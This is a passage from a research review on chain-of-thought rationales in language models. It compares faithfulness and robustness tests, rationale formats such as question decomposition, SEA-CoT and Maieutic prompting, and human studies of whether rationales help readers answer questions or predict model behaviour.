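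Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, edited partial solutions to arithmetic problems in much the same way as the faithfulness tests, but scored the results in the opposite direction. Their measure is

$$\text{robustness} = \frac{\text{accuracy after a corrupted rationale}}{\text{accuracy after the original rationale}}.$$

A robustness score near 1 is good because the model reached the right answer despite the error, but the same score would be a bad sign in a test of whether the answer depends on the rationale. On GSM8K, all of Gemma's original answers were correct and 3.9% became wrong after an error, so its robustness by this formula would be about 0.96. Jia and Mu treat the same result as evidence that the written reasoning hardly constrained the answer.

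The effect of model size can also be interpreted in two ways. Aravindan and Kejriwal found that small models lost 50% to 60% of their accuracy when given a false calculation, while larger ones lost much less. They describe size as protection against errors. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models' answers depended less on their rationales, and they describe this as a loss of faithfulness. Both results may arise because a more capable model can find the answer without the rationale.

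Which reading matters depends on the source of the rationale and the user's reason for reading it. If part of the rationale comes from a web page or another program, a model that resists a false step protects the user. If the user wants to learn why the model chose the bathtub, the rationale explains less when the model would have chosen it anyway. Open self-correction helps in both cases, because the model reaches the right answer and the text shows how it dealt with the error. Studies therefore need to report it separately from cases where the model silently ignores the error, even though the labels are still unreliable.

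Neither reading implies that the answer would stay the same if the question changed. A model that answers "bathtub" because the question contains "wet" will do so however the rationale is edited, but it may not if the question says Lena's umbrella is "soaked" instead.

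## Comparisons of different forms of rationale

Breaking a rationale into sub-questions makes the answer depend on it more, at least when experimenters test this by inserting mistakes. There is much less evidence that any form of rationale makes answers more robust to changes in the question. The comparisons are also hard to interpret because a single method may prescribe a structure for its rationales, sample more of them than other methods do, and choose among them by a special rule. Any of these could explain a better score.

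### Five methods on one model

Yeo and colleagues made the broadest comparison on commonsense questions, scoring robustness, faithfulness and usefulness together. They used OpenBookQA, QASC and StrategyQA, and a version of Llama 2 70B compressed to four bits per weight. The five methods were:

- Plain chain of thought, with one rationale per question.
- Self-consistency, with ten sampled rationales and a vote. The explanation was the most probable rationale that reached the winning answer.
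- Question decomposition, in which the model lists sub-questions, answers them and draws a conclusion, all in one reply.
- Self-Refine, in which the model grades its own rationale for factuality, relevance and informativeness, and rewrites it until the grades are good enough.
- SEA-CoT, their own method, which votes like self-consistency but picks the explanation differently.

Self-Refine can change the answer as well as the explanation. In an example about looking at Mount Rushmore from miles away, the initial rationale is that distant mountains seem closer, which leads to a wrong option and scores 5 points out of 15. The next version scores 8 and leads to another wrong option. The last version is that distant objects take up less of the field of view, which leads to the right option and scores 15.

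To test robustness and faithfulness, the team had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each rationale or add a mistake to it, then had Llama answer again. To measure usefulness, they trained T5-base with the rationales and calculated a leakage-adjusted simulatability score. As they describe it, this score measures how much the rationales help T5 reach the correct answer rather than Llama's answer, so it favours methods that get more questions right.

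Another test of faithfulness uses GPT-4 to make a small edit to the question so that a different option becomes right. One example asks what would supplement a squirrel's caloric needs, and the answer is nuts. Changing "squirrel" to "bear" is supposed to make the answer fish, although bears eat nuts too. If Llama gets both versions right but its rationale for the edited question contains none of the changed words, the rationale counts as unfaithful.

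SEA-CoT had the best average score on all three datasets, and on OpenBookQA it beat most of the other methods by more than 75%. Self-Refine did poorly overall but scored well on the mistake test. Yeo and colleagues attribute this to its weak accuracy, since a model with low confidence in its answer changes it more readily.

### How SEA-CoT picks an explanation

SEA-CoT samples ten rationales and takes the majority answer. It then scores each rationale *e* that reached this answer:

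$$S(e) = P_{\text{entail}}(e) + \frac{|W_e \cap W_c|}{|W_e \cup W_c|}.$$

The first term is Llama's own estimate of the probability of entailment between the rationale and the question with its answer. The second measures word overlap between $W_e$, the set of key words in the rationale, and $W_c$, the set of key words in the question and answer, with common words such as "the" excluded. The rationale with the highest sum becomes the explanation.

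For Lena's question and the answer "bathtub", $W_c$ contains eight words: Lena, comes, home, wet, umbrella, leave, dry and bathtub. The entailment probabilities below are invented.

| Rationale | Entailment | Overlap | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water from the cloth runs safely down a drain. | 0.85 | 0/13 = 0 | 0.85 |
| A wet umbrella drips, and a bathtub drains. | 0.80 | 3/10 = 0.30 | 1.10 |
| Lena should leave the wet umbrella in the bathtub to dry. | 0.95 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 1.70 |

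The rule selects the last sentence, which gives no reason. The entailment score might not always favour such a sentence, but the overlap score does, because each word in a rationale that is not in the question lowers that score. This is a problem for commonsense questions, where a good rationale has to supply a fact that the question leaves out.

Yeo and colleagues see overlap as a sign that the rationale engages with the question. On a StrategyQA question that mentions Amish cousins, they fault the plain chain of thought for never mentioning the cousins, although it reached the right answer.

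SEA-CoT's rule chooses a rationale only after the vote, so SEA-CoT and self-consistency always give the same answer from the same ten samples. The chosen rationale accounts for only one of the winning votes, but the tests show Llama that rationale alone. If seven of the ten rationales supported the bathtub, corrupting one would leave at least six votes for it, even if Llama changed its answer when shown only the corrupted one. The flip rates therefore describe how Llama responds to a single rationale, not how the voting procedure does.

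### Five selection rules on StrategyQA

To see what the selection rule contributes, Yeo and colleagues compared five ways of choosing among the rationales for the majority answer. Lower scores are better in the paraphrase and counterfactual columns, and higher scores are better in the other two.

| Rule | Flips after a paraphrase | Counterfactual unfaithfulness | Flips after a mistake | Utility |
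|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 6.1% | 6.44% | 62.17% | 11.87 |
| Highest probability (self-consistency) | 1.8% | 6.6% | 61.8% | 12.59 |
| Overlap alone | 1.56% | 5.04% | 70.83% | 14.88 |
| Entailment alone | 2.38% | 5.46% | 69.99% | 13.46 |
| Overlap and entailment (SEA-CoT) | 1.2% | 3.81% | 61.24% | 16.97 |

SEA-CoT scores best on every test except the mistake test, where it scores worst. On paraphrases, the flip rate is 6.1% with random choice, 1.8% with the most probable rationale and 1.2% with SEA-CoT, so most of the improvement doesn't require the new rule. If each test used 500 rationales, the difference between the last two rates would be three answers. SEA-CoT's gain in utility is more distinctive.

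Yeo and colleagues attribute SEA-CoT's weakness on the mistake test to its high accuracy. That could explain why it flips less often than Self-Refine, but not why it flips almost ten points less often than overlap alone, because both rules start from the same majority answers. Oddly, overlap and entailment each raise the flip rate when used alone but not when combined.

The average score hides this weakness. Yeo and colleagues normalize each of the four measures to between 0 and 1, reverse the two where lower is better, and take the mean. Dividing the StrategyQA figures by 100 would give 0.698 for overlap alone, 0.683 for SEA-CoT and 0.654 for random choice. Rescaling each measure so that the worst rule gets 0 and the best gets 1 would give 0.77, 0.75 and 0.04. Overlap alone comes first either way, but its lead over random choice grows from 0.044 to 0.73. A lead of over 75% is therefore much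 easier to obtain with the second method.

The gap between mistake flips and paraphrase flips is 60.0 points for both SEA-CoT and ordinary self-consistency, and 69.3 points for overlap alone, so SEA-CoT's full selection rule brings no improvement by this measure.

The average also supports the surprising claim that a 7B model with SEA-CoT gives more interpretable rationales than the 70B model with the other methods. On StrategyQA, the 7B model changes its answer after 3.79% of paraphrases and has 7.81% counterfactual unfaithfulness, both worse than the 70B model with self-consistency. It does better on utility (15.97) and on how often it changes its answer after mistakes (70.62%). But a smaller model may follow a mistake simply because it has less knowledge, which doesn't mean its own rationales explain its answers better.

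### Problems with the tests

The study has no direct-prompting baseline, and its robustness test rewords the rationale, not the question. The counterfactual test does change the question, but it keeps only pairs where Llama answered both versions correctly. A robustness test would need the discarded pairs, because they include the cases where the edit led Llama to a wrong answer.

Filtering the edits also affects the flip rates. GPT-3.5 checked the edits it had written, and the team kept a paraphrase only if GPT-3.5's answer stayed the same and a mistake only if the answer changed. This removes bad paraphrases and trivial mistakes, but it also selects edits by the result the test is supposed to measure. If GPT-3.5 and Llama tend to respond to edits in the same way, the filter makes every method look better on both tests. SEA-CoT's 1.2% is therefore probably lower than its flip rate would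 be on unfiltered paraphrases.

The selection rule and the counterfactual test both partly depend on word overlap. The changed words are part of the new question, so a rule that prefers rationales repeating the question will tend to pick ones that pass the test. For the bear question, "A bear needs calories, and fish is food" would pass, while "Large animals near rivers catch salmon" would fail even though it responds to the change just as well.

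This circularity may not explain the whole improvement, though. With 50 candidates per question instead of ten, SEA-CoT could choose rationales with even more overlap, yet its counterfactual unfaithfulness rose from 3.81% to 6.49%, about the same as random choice among ten. Yeo and colleagues suggest that more candidates make it harder to satisfy every criterion at once. The measure may also be too noisy for differences of two or three points to mean much.

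The tests were different for question decomposition. GPT-3.5 edited only one sub-question and its answer, so Llama could still copy an intact conclusion from the rest of the rationale. The counterfactual test looked for the changed word only in the sub-answers, although it might appear in a sub-question. Both choices could lower the method's scores for reasons unrelated to the form of its rationales.

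### Sub-questions in one context or several

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) gives a better test of structure. The study used a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3 and 300 questions each from OpenBookQA, StrategyQA, TruthfulQA and HotpotQA (factual questions that require several steps). All few-shot prompts used the same 14 example questions. For every method, the study sampled five outputs and kept the one that a separate model scored highest, so extra sampling doesn't obviously favour one form.

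They tried two kinds of decomposition. In *chain-of-thought decomposition*, the model writes and answers the sub-questions in one reply, with the original question in view. *Factored decomposition* separates the work:

1. The model sees Lena's question and lists sub-questions, such as what a wet umbrella does while it dries.
2. It answers each sub-question in a fresh context that contains neither the original question nor the other sub-questions.
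3. It uses these answers to revise the remaining sub-questions, and repeats the process until it has enough information.
4. It sees the original question again, together with all the sub-questions and their answers, and chooses an option.

In the table, the truncation score is higher when the model needs more of its rationale to reach its final answer. The suggestion is a sentence in which the user says they think a particular wrong option is correct. Accuracy after the suggestion is clean accuracy minus the reported drop. The figures are averages over the four datasets, except in the rows for OpenBookQA and StrategyQA.

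| | Examples without rationales | Chain of thought | Sub-questions, one context | Sub-questions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA accuracy | 88.0% | 91.0% | 90.3% | 85.7% |
| StrategyQA accuracy | 79.0% | 87.0% | 88.0% | 83.0% |
| Accuracy on all four datasets | 79.7% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers changed by a mistake | | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Truncation score | | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
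| Drop after a wrong suggestion (points) | 16.6 | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |
| Accuracy after a wrong suggestion | 63.1% | 64.7% | 56.5% | 72.6% |

Sub-questions tripled the share of answers that changed after a mistake, with almost no loss of accuracy. Radhakrishnan and colleagues suggest that the links between steps are clearer when one sub-question uses the answer to another. Each sub-answer may also contain more information than a typical sentence in free text, making a random mistake more likely to affect something important. The researchers judged that over two-thirds of the corrupted rationales contained errors that should almost certainly have changed the answer, so many mistakes may have had no effect on the model's answers even with separate contexts. Effects were smallest on OpenBookQA, as one would expect if the model could answer most of that dataset's questions without a rationale.

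For the test that adds a wrong suggestion to the prompt, the study does have a direct-prompting baseline. The suggestion lowered accuracy by 21.3 points with chain of thought and by 16.6 points with direct prompting. Chain of thought remained slightly more accurate, but only because it started higher. Answering sub-questions in one context did worse still. Only answering them in separate contexts made the answers clearly more robust, because the model can't see the user's suggestion while it answers a sub-question. For example, when it answers what a wet umbrella does while it dries, it can't see that the user favours "the bed" as the answer to the main question.

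These averages include two datasets with only two options, where the suggested answer is always the only alternative. Radhakrishnan and colleagues warn that this probably skews the results. The methods ranked differently under another bias, in which the right option was (A) in every worked example. Accuracy on questions with other answers fell by 7.1 points without rationales, 1.2 with chain of thought and 2.8 with sub-questions answered in one context. It rose by 2.1 points, probably by chance, when the sub-questions were answered in separate contexts. Rationales therefore made the model less sensitive to a pattern in the examples but more easily swayed by a user's opinion.

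Separate contexts reduce the number of hidden influences on the answer, but don't necessarily reveal them. In a related experiment, users described their views before asking about politics, philosophy or language technology. With separate contexts, 14.7% of answers disagreed with the user, compared with 4.7% for chain of thought. Radhakrishnan and colleagues did not count this as greater faithfulness, because the model had probably left the user's views out of its sub-questions.

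Separate contexts also cause practical problems. The model sometimes generated sub-questions that made no sense alone, got no answer and repeated them. On OpenBookQA, the method was 2.3 points less accurate than prompting with examples without rationales, even though the worked examples may have favoured it, since the team originally chose and revised them for this method.

### Trees of claims

A rationale can also be a tree of claims that support or oppose each other. *Maieutic Prompting* (Jung, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method that uses such a tree to judge whether a statement is true. The model, an early version of GPT-3, writes reasons for both answers. For "A bathtub is a good place to dry a wet umbrella", it might write "True, because the water runs down the drain" and "False, because the umbrella gets in the way".

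The method then asks GPT-3 about each reason and its negation. If GPT-3 calls both true or both false, the reason is unreliable, and GPT-3 has to write reasons for and against it in turn. The tree has at most two levels below the statement. The method removes branches that never reach a reliable claim, and gives each reliable claim *E* at the end of a branch the weight

$$w_E = \frac{p(\text{true} \mid E) - p(\text{true} \mid \neg E)}{p(\text{true} \mid E) + p(\text{true} \mid \neg E)}.$$

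A separate small model, trained on natural language inference, classifies which claims support or contradict each other. Each of these links is a constraint with a weight of 1. A standard algorithm then labels every claim and the original statement as true or false to maximize the total weight of satisfied constraints.

Suppose the claim about the drain has a weight of 0.8 and the claim about the umbrella being in the way has a weight of 0.3. Accepting the drain claim, rejecting the umbrella claim and calling the statement true gives a total satisfied weight of 2.8, with 0.8 from the drain claim and 2 from the links. The opposite choice gives 2.3, so the method outputs "true".

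This method connects the rationale to the answer more firmly than free text does. A reader can calculate that the answer would change if the weight of the second claim rose above 0.8. But the tree shows only the last stage of the decision. It doesn't show why GPT-3 treats the claim that the water runs down the drain as true, or why it generated these reasons rather than others.

Jung and colleagues also report greater robustness. CREAK, one of their three datasets, tests everyday knowledge about particular people, characters and things. Its contrast set pairs similar statements that have opposite answers, like "Barack Obama has daughters" and "Barack Obama has no daughter". In the table, "generated knowledge" means that GPT-3 writes relevant facts before answering. All the prompting methods used the same model and six worked examples.

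| Method | Ordinary statements | Contrast set | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 60.3% | 55.2% | 5.1 |
| Chain of thought | 64.8% | 59.4% | 5.4 |
| Self-consistency | 70.5% | 64.8% | 5.7 |
| Generated knowledge | 75.4% | 68.2% | 7.2 |
| Maieutic prompting | 85.2% | 77.4% | 7.8 |
| T5-11B, trained on the dataset | 89.5% | 75.2% | 14.3 |

Maieutic prompting was the most accurate method on the contrast set, but its accuracy also dropped the most of the five prompting methods. Jung and colleagues write that its lead over the baselines widens substantially on such tests. This is true for the trained models, but its lead over the other prompts shrinks, for example from 24.9 to 22.2 points over direct prompting. In relative terms, all five prompts lost between 8% and 10% of their accuracy.

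The comparison is useful because few robustness studies both include direct prompting and test commonsense knowledge. No form of rationale appears to have reduced the drop. However, the two columns come from different sets of statements, so part of the drop may be due to harder statements rather than sensitivity to wording.

On Com2Sense, another dataset with paired statements, Maieutic prompting got 75.0% of the statements right and both statements right in 68.7% of the pairs. A trained model, UnifiedQA-3B, scored 71.3% and 51.3%. The method's consistency is impressive but not very surprising, since it checks its claims against their negations, and the statements in a pair are often nearly negations of each other. Jung and colleagues did not report pairwise accuracy for the other prompts.

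### Structure, sampling and selection

Several of these experiments changed one factor at a time. The table shows the effect of each change, in points. The effects were measured on different models and datasets, so their sizes are only roughly comparable.

| Study | Change | Accuracy | Answers changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radhakrishnan and colleagues | Sub-questions instead of free text | −0.4 | +19.1 |
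| Radhakrishnan and colleagues | Separate contexts for the sub-questions | −3.8 | +4.9 |
| Jung and colleagues | Two levels of claims instead of one | +11.2 | not tested |
| Jung and colleagues | Three reasons for each answer instead of one | +10.1 | not tested |
| Yeo and colleagues | 50 candidate rationales instead of ten | not reported | +7.2 |
| Yeo and colleagues | SEA-CoT's rule instead of highest probability | none | −0.6 |
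| Yeo and colleagues | Overlap alone instead of highest probability | none | +9.0 |

The 19-point rise from sub-questions is the best evidence that structure matters, because the number of samples stayed the same. But structure alone does little for accuracy. On StrategyQA, Jung and colleagues also asked GPT-3 to break each question into two or three smaller ones first. This changed the accuracy of chain of thought from 58.2% to 57.9%, and that of Maieutic prompting from 60.7% to 61.4%.

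The tree's gains in accuracy don't come from the number of samples alone. Self-consistency used 20 rationales per statement and scored 61.4% on Com2Sense, while a tree with at most 18 claims scored 72.5%. A tree with only one level scored 61.3%, so the advantage appeared only when GPT-3 also generated reasons for its reasons. Much of the advantage also depended on a separate inference model, which self-consistency didn't have. When Jung and colleagues replaced that model with GPT-3's own probabilities, accuracy fell to 65.6%, a loss of about seven of the 11 points.

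Combining many rationales seems to matter more for stability across prompts. Jung and colleagues tried three sets of worked examples and five orders of the same examples. Accuracy varied much less with self-consistency and Maieutic prompting than with direct prompting or a single chain of thought. Maieutic prompting was only slightly more stable than self-consistency.

*Large Language Models Are Also Good Prototypical Commonsense Reasoners* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests prompts that ask GPT-3.5 for reasoning, for relevant knowledge, or for several lines of reasoning that it then summarizes. On StrategyQA, these prompts scored 57.6%, 60.3% and 60.7%, respectively, compared with 58.5% for examples alone. Li, Chen and colleagues argue that the resulting text makes the model's reasoning more transparent, but the accuracy figures can't show this. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) warns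 against treating a chain of thought as sufficient for interpretability without further verification.

### Self-consistency and faithfulness

Voting might improve accuracy but reduce faithfulness. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, tested this on 100 problems from GSM8K, so the evidence is about arithmetic rather than common sense. Each model answered every problem with one, five and 20 sampled rationales, and also directly, without reasoning. Mehta counted a rationale as faithful if its answer differed from the direct one, assuming that the reasoning had then influenced the answer.

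| Model | Accuracy, one sample | Accuracy, five samples | Faithfulness, one sample | Faithfulness, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.0% | 90.0% | 0.540 | 0.510 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.0% | 74.3% | 0.270 | 0.891 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98.0% | 99.0% | 0.440 | 0.476 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.0% | 86.0% | 0.260 | 0.212 |

Mehta concludes that the effect depends on the model, and that Claude overthinks when it has to produce several rationales. But the faithfulness score describes individual rationales. A model samples each one in the same way whether there will be one or 20, and the vote takes place afterwards, so the expected score should be the same in every condition, as it roughly is for the other three models.

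Claude's figures are hard to reconcile. On the same problems and with the same prompts, 73% of its rationales agreed with the direct answer when it was given one sample, but only 11% did with five samples. A fault in collecting or reading the answers seems a more likely explanation than overthinking. Claude's loss of accuracy could also easily be due to chance (p = 0.58). The study therefore gives little evidence of a trade-off, even for arithmetic.

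Voting could still create a trade-off through the rationales it discards. If a model usually gives the majority answer without any reasoning, voting will discard many of the rationales that led it to a different answer, which are the ones that count as faithful on Mehta's test. This seems especially likely on easy commonsense questions, where a model often has its answer before it writes a rationale. Comparing the rationales that voting keeps with those it discards would show whether this happens, which an average over all the samples can't.

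## Studies of how rationales affect people

Rationales make readers more confident that they can predict a model's answers, but there is little evidence that their predictions get much better. A reader who sees the rationale about dripping umbrellas and draining bathtubs may then answer Lena's question correctly herself, which is useful even if she learns nothing about the model from it. She may be able to predict what the model will choose for Omar's raincoat, or she may just trust the model more. Researchers have tested each of these effects, though they have mostly measured trust indirectly.

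### Whether readers answer better

Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, had crowd workers answer StrategyQA questions before and after seeing a model's rationale. Eighty workers took part. Five answered each question, and their majority vote counted as the readers' answer. The rationales came from GPT-3 and two sizes of T5, all of which gave their answer before their reasons. Joshi and colleagues left out CommonsenseQA because people already answer its questions better than models do, so this kind of help matters less for a question like Lena's.

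| Source of the rationales | Readers wrong before, right after | Readers right both times | Readers wrong after | Readers' accuracy after | Model's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 20.3% | 53.9% | 25.8% | 74.2% | 60.0% |
| T5-3B | 18.1% | 46.7% | 35.2% | 64.8% | 56.7% |
| T5-large | 15.1% | 40.8% | 44.1% | 55.9% | 67.0% |
| All three | 17.8% | 47.2% | 35.0% | 65.0% | |

Joshi and colleagues count a rationale as useful only if it changes a reader's wrong answer to the right one, which happened in 17.8% of cases. On OpenBookQA, the figure was 15.3%. These figures don't show whether rationales improved accuracy overall, because the readers who were wrong afterwards include some who never knew the answer and some whom the rationale misled. Accuracy before reading could have been anywhere from 47% to 82%.

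Readers of GPT-3's rationales were right 18 points more often than readers of T5-large's, although T5-large was the most accurate of the three models. An accurate model may therefore produce rationales that don't help people much.

Some of the useful cases may be due to luck. Before reading any explanation, the workers agreed with each other only slightly more than they would by chance, so many of their first answers were probably guesses. Someone who guesses at random between two answers, twice, goes from wrong to right a quarter of the time. The instructions may also have encouraged workers to change their minds. In one example they were given, a person first denies that surgery can prevent an existential crisis, then switches to "yes" because the explanation claims that surgery helps people find meaning.

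A false rationale can still be useful. One published example is the question of whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. The rationale dates the movement to the late 1600s, more than two centuries too early, but it still led readers to the right answer.

Joshi and colleagues also tested whether readers could apply what they had learned to three kinds of follow-up question, which GPT-3 generated and people checked. Some rephrased the original question. Others reversed its answer, such as asking whether the Moscow Kremlin is bigger than Disneyland when the original asked whether it would fit inside Disneyland. A third kind relied on similar reasoning, such as asking whether oranges can be bad for health after a question about fruit rich in vitamin C. Workers answered each follow-up question before and after reading the rationale for the original.

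Useful rationales raised accuracy on the follow-up questions, while those that left readers with the wrong answer to the original question often lowered it. Joshi and colleagues chart these changes. The figures below are almost certainly accuracy after reading. Their appendix describes these as changes too, but a rise of 90 points is hardly possible among readers who mostly knew the answer already.

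| Follow-up question | Models' useful rationales | Models' rationales, readers right both times | Models' rationales, readers wrong after | Human-written useful rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | 72.3% | 90.5% | 24.3% | 94.7% |
| Answer reversed | 68.2% | 55.0% | 39.3% | 79.5% |
| Similar reasoning | 45.7% | 71.8% | 38.5% | 74.4% |

The 24.3% for rephrased questions is partly a result of the study's design, because readers had just got the same question wrong in its original wording. The questions with similar reasoning are a better test of learning. On these, readers of the models' useful rationales did slightly worse than guessing, while readers of useful human-written rationales were right about three-quarters of the time. Many readers probably took the answer from the model's rationale without learning a fact they could use again.

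It is hard to train a model to write more useful rationales. Joshi and colleagues rewarded T5-large for rationales that helped another model with follow-up questions. The share of useful rationales rose from 15.1% to 17.0%, and the share that left readers with the wrong answer fell from 44.1% to 40.2%. With 458 test questions, both changes could easily be due to chance.

### What human-written rationales contain

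A rationale can improve a reader's score just by stating the answer. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) examined how often the human-written rationales in CoS-E and ECQA do this, and how often they supply background knowledge that helps answer the question. Three people judged each item by majority vote.

| Test | Questions | CoS-E | ECQA |
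|---|---|---|---|
| Raters find background knowledge in the rationale | 120 | 30.0% | 85.8% |
| Raters think it gives the answer away | 120 | 43.3% | 83.3% |
| People can name the answer from the rationale alone | 100 | 43% | 78% |
| Raters prefer it to a restatement of the question and answer | 100 | 3% | 73% |

For Lena's question, a restatement would be "Lena should leave her wet umbrella in the bathtub to dry". Raters had to choose an explanation for someone who lacked the necessary background knowledge. For 92% of the CoS-E questions, they chose neither the original rationale nor the restatement.

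One of the researchers also sorted all 1,221 rationales in CoS-E's development set. Only 11.6% supplied background knowledge, 51.5% revealed the answer, and 43.7% did neither. One of the last kind was "This word is most relevant", offered as the reason someone would like a large house.

Ratings of a rationale depend on which other rationale raters see beside it. The first row of the table comes from showing CoS-E and ECQA rationales together. When Sun and colleagues instead paired each set with rationales written by T5, using the same 120 questions, the share with background knowledge rose to 46% for CoS-E and fell to 63% for ECQA. CoS-E probably looked poor beside ECQA's longer texts. The human-written rationales still did better than T5's. Background knowledge appeared in 38% of T5's rationales when it was trained on CoS-E and 42% when it was trained on ECQA.

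ECQA is the better source, but its rationales always begin with the right option, which makes it easy to find the answer without following the reasons. Sun and colleagues trained a small model on questions, some with these rationales, and then gave it a rationale with every test question. It scored 94% when the rationales' sentences were in their original order and 77% when they were shuffled. A person who read enough of these rationales might also notice that the answer comes first.

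The raters in these tests judged whether a rationale would help someone, but nobody measured whether readers then answered more questions correctly.

### Whether readers predict the model better

Researchers can test how well people understand a model by showing them its answer and rationale for one question and asking them to predict its answer to another. This is called *counterfactual simulatability*. Unlike in the tests with a trained observer model, a rationale that states the original answer doesn't directly give away the answer people have to predict.

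Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested whether people could use a model's explanation to infer its answers to related questions. They used StrategyQA and explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models generated ten related questions for each explanation. Three crowd workers then judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each question, using their own common sense to fill gaps. Questions without an implied answer didn't count. *Precision* is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gave the answer people inferred.

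| Model | Explanation before the answer | Explanation after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 77.3% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4 | 81.1% | 83.9% |

An explanation written before the answer might be expected to reveal more about how the model reached it, but it made little difference here.

Average precision was about 80%, but this doesn't show how much the explanations helped, because there was no comparison without them. The models answered about 76% of the original StrategyQA questions correctly. If the related questions were equally hard, a reader who ignored the explanation and always predicted the right answer would have been right almost as often. People could infer an answer for only 59% of the related questions, so the explanations led to a correct prediction for just under half of these questions.

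The explanations evidently did influence what people predicted. When Chen and colleagues had a model generate explanations for the answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. But following an explanation helps only when the model behaves as the explanation suggests. In one example, GPT-4 answers that a bacon sandwich is hard to find in Casablanca, with the explanation that people there seldom eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer for pork belly, but GPT-4 answers that it is not hard to find.

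Explanations that people found more convincing were no better for predicting the model. Chen and colleagues compared four explanations of each question and found a correlation of only 0.02 between precision and how plausible people found the explanations. Precision is noisy here because it rests on about six usable questions per explanation. Noise weakens the measured correlation, but a strong relationship would probably still have shown up. Training models to write explanations that people like may therefore not make the models easier to predict.

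Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added the missing comparison by testing the same people without GPT-4's explanations in one phase and with them in another. The 28 volunteers were students, most of whom used language models frequently. They saw a StrategyQA question, GPT-4's answer and a changed version of the question, then predicted GPT-4's answer to the changed version. They also rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that they could work out the answer.

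| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |
| All predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Facts added to the question | 76% | 82% |
| A key term replaced by a related one | 76% | 80% |
| "Some", "most" and similar words changed | 82% | 84% |
| An assumption reversed | 36% | 40% |
| Related questions written by three models | 53% | 53% |

Confidence rose by more than a quarter of the scale's range, while accuracy rose by two points. Each phase had 700 predictions, so the accuracy gain is about 14 more correct predictions, which could be due to chance. The gains for individual kinds of question are even less certain, since most are based on 100 predictions.

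Questions that reversed an assumption were especially hard, and participants did worse than chance at predicting GPT-4's answers to them. One such question asks whether, if France had a president instead of a king, the president would visit Berlin. Some participants wrote that the explanation didn't mention the changed condition. Others had predicted correctly at first but changed their minds because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's answer.

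The rise in confidence may be somewhat exaggerated, because the guidelines told participants that the explanation gave the model's reasoning about the changed question, when it was about the original. Anyone who believed this had good reason to feel confident. Even so, the result is a reason not to rely on asking users whether an explanation helped them understand a model, since most of these participants would probably have said yes.

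Hong and Roth conclude that explanations consistently help both people and language models make predictions. The results for language models look much stronger, but they aren't directly comparable because the model acting as judge, unlike people, could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong prediction. When GPT-3.5 was the judge and GPT-4 had reasoned before answering, explanations raised the judge's average accuracy from 44% to 74%. They raised the share of questions it attempted from 52% to 85%, but its accuracy on those questions barely changed, from 84% to 86%. If it had tossed a coin for the rest, its overall accuracy would have risen from about 68% to 81%, a substantial gain but less than half of the reported 30 points. The language models' predictions also matched people's only about 60% of the time, so they are a poor substitute for human participants.

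### Arguments for right and wrong options

*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people resist bad arguments about everyday life, where they have plenty of experience. It used 50 questions from CommonsenseQA and 50 from Social IQa. For each question, the study took the official answer and one random wrong option, and GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each.

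For instance, one question asks where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the official answer is the bedroom. The argument for this answer is that a bedroom is quiet and private, while the argument against it is that many people share one.

Five people rated each option from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) after reading the argument for it, the argument against it, or both. This gave 3,000 new ratings. The ratings made without reading arguments came from the team's earlier study of doubtful answer keys. The team also collected 13,600 ratings from 17 language models.

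| Raters and questions | Option | No argument | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, CommonsenseQA | right | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
| People, CommonsenseQA | wrong | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |
| People, Social IQa | right | 4.11 | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
| People, Social IQa | wrong | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| OpenAI models, CommonsenseQA | right | 4.30 | 4.55 | 2.56 | 3.76 |
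| OpenAI models, CommonsenseQA | wrong | 2.24 | 3.27 | 1.48 | 2.49 |
| Other models, CommonsenseQA | right | 3.64 | 3.95 | 2.43 | 3.28 |
| Other models, CommonsenseQA | wrong | 2.41 | 3.32 | 1.94 | 2.70 |

Arguments for the right option lowered people's ratings of it. Palta and colleagues suggest that defending something obvious makes readers doubt that it is obvious. Alternatively, the new raters may have used the ends of the scale less than the earlier ones did, which would lower high ratings and raise low ones whatever the argument.

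Comparing ratings after arguments for and against an option avoids this problem, since both sets of ratings are new. People rated the same option 0.6 to 1.1 points higher after an argument for it than after an argument against it. For language models, the difference was 1.3 to 2.0 points. These are large effects on a five-point scale, especially because the arguments contained no new evidence about the situation, only circumstances that might make the option more or less likely.

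The arguments sometimes cancelled the advantage of the right answer. On Social IQa, people rated wrong options with a supporting argument 2.81 on average, slightly above the 2.72 for right options with an opposing argument. On CommonsenseQA, people still favoured the right options, by 3.28 to 2.86, but both groups of models favoured the wrong ones. However, each person rated only one option, and someone who sees the right and wrong options side by side may be harder to persuade.

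The ratings measure how readily people accept an option, which is not quite the same as trust in a model. They are still relevant to rationale prompting, because a model that picks the wrong option usually gives reasons for it and seldom lists the objections. Its readers are in a similar position to the people who saw only the supporting argument, which raised their ratings of wrong options by almost half a point.

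### Trust without better prediction

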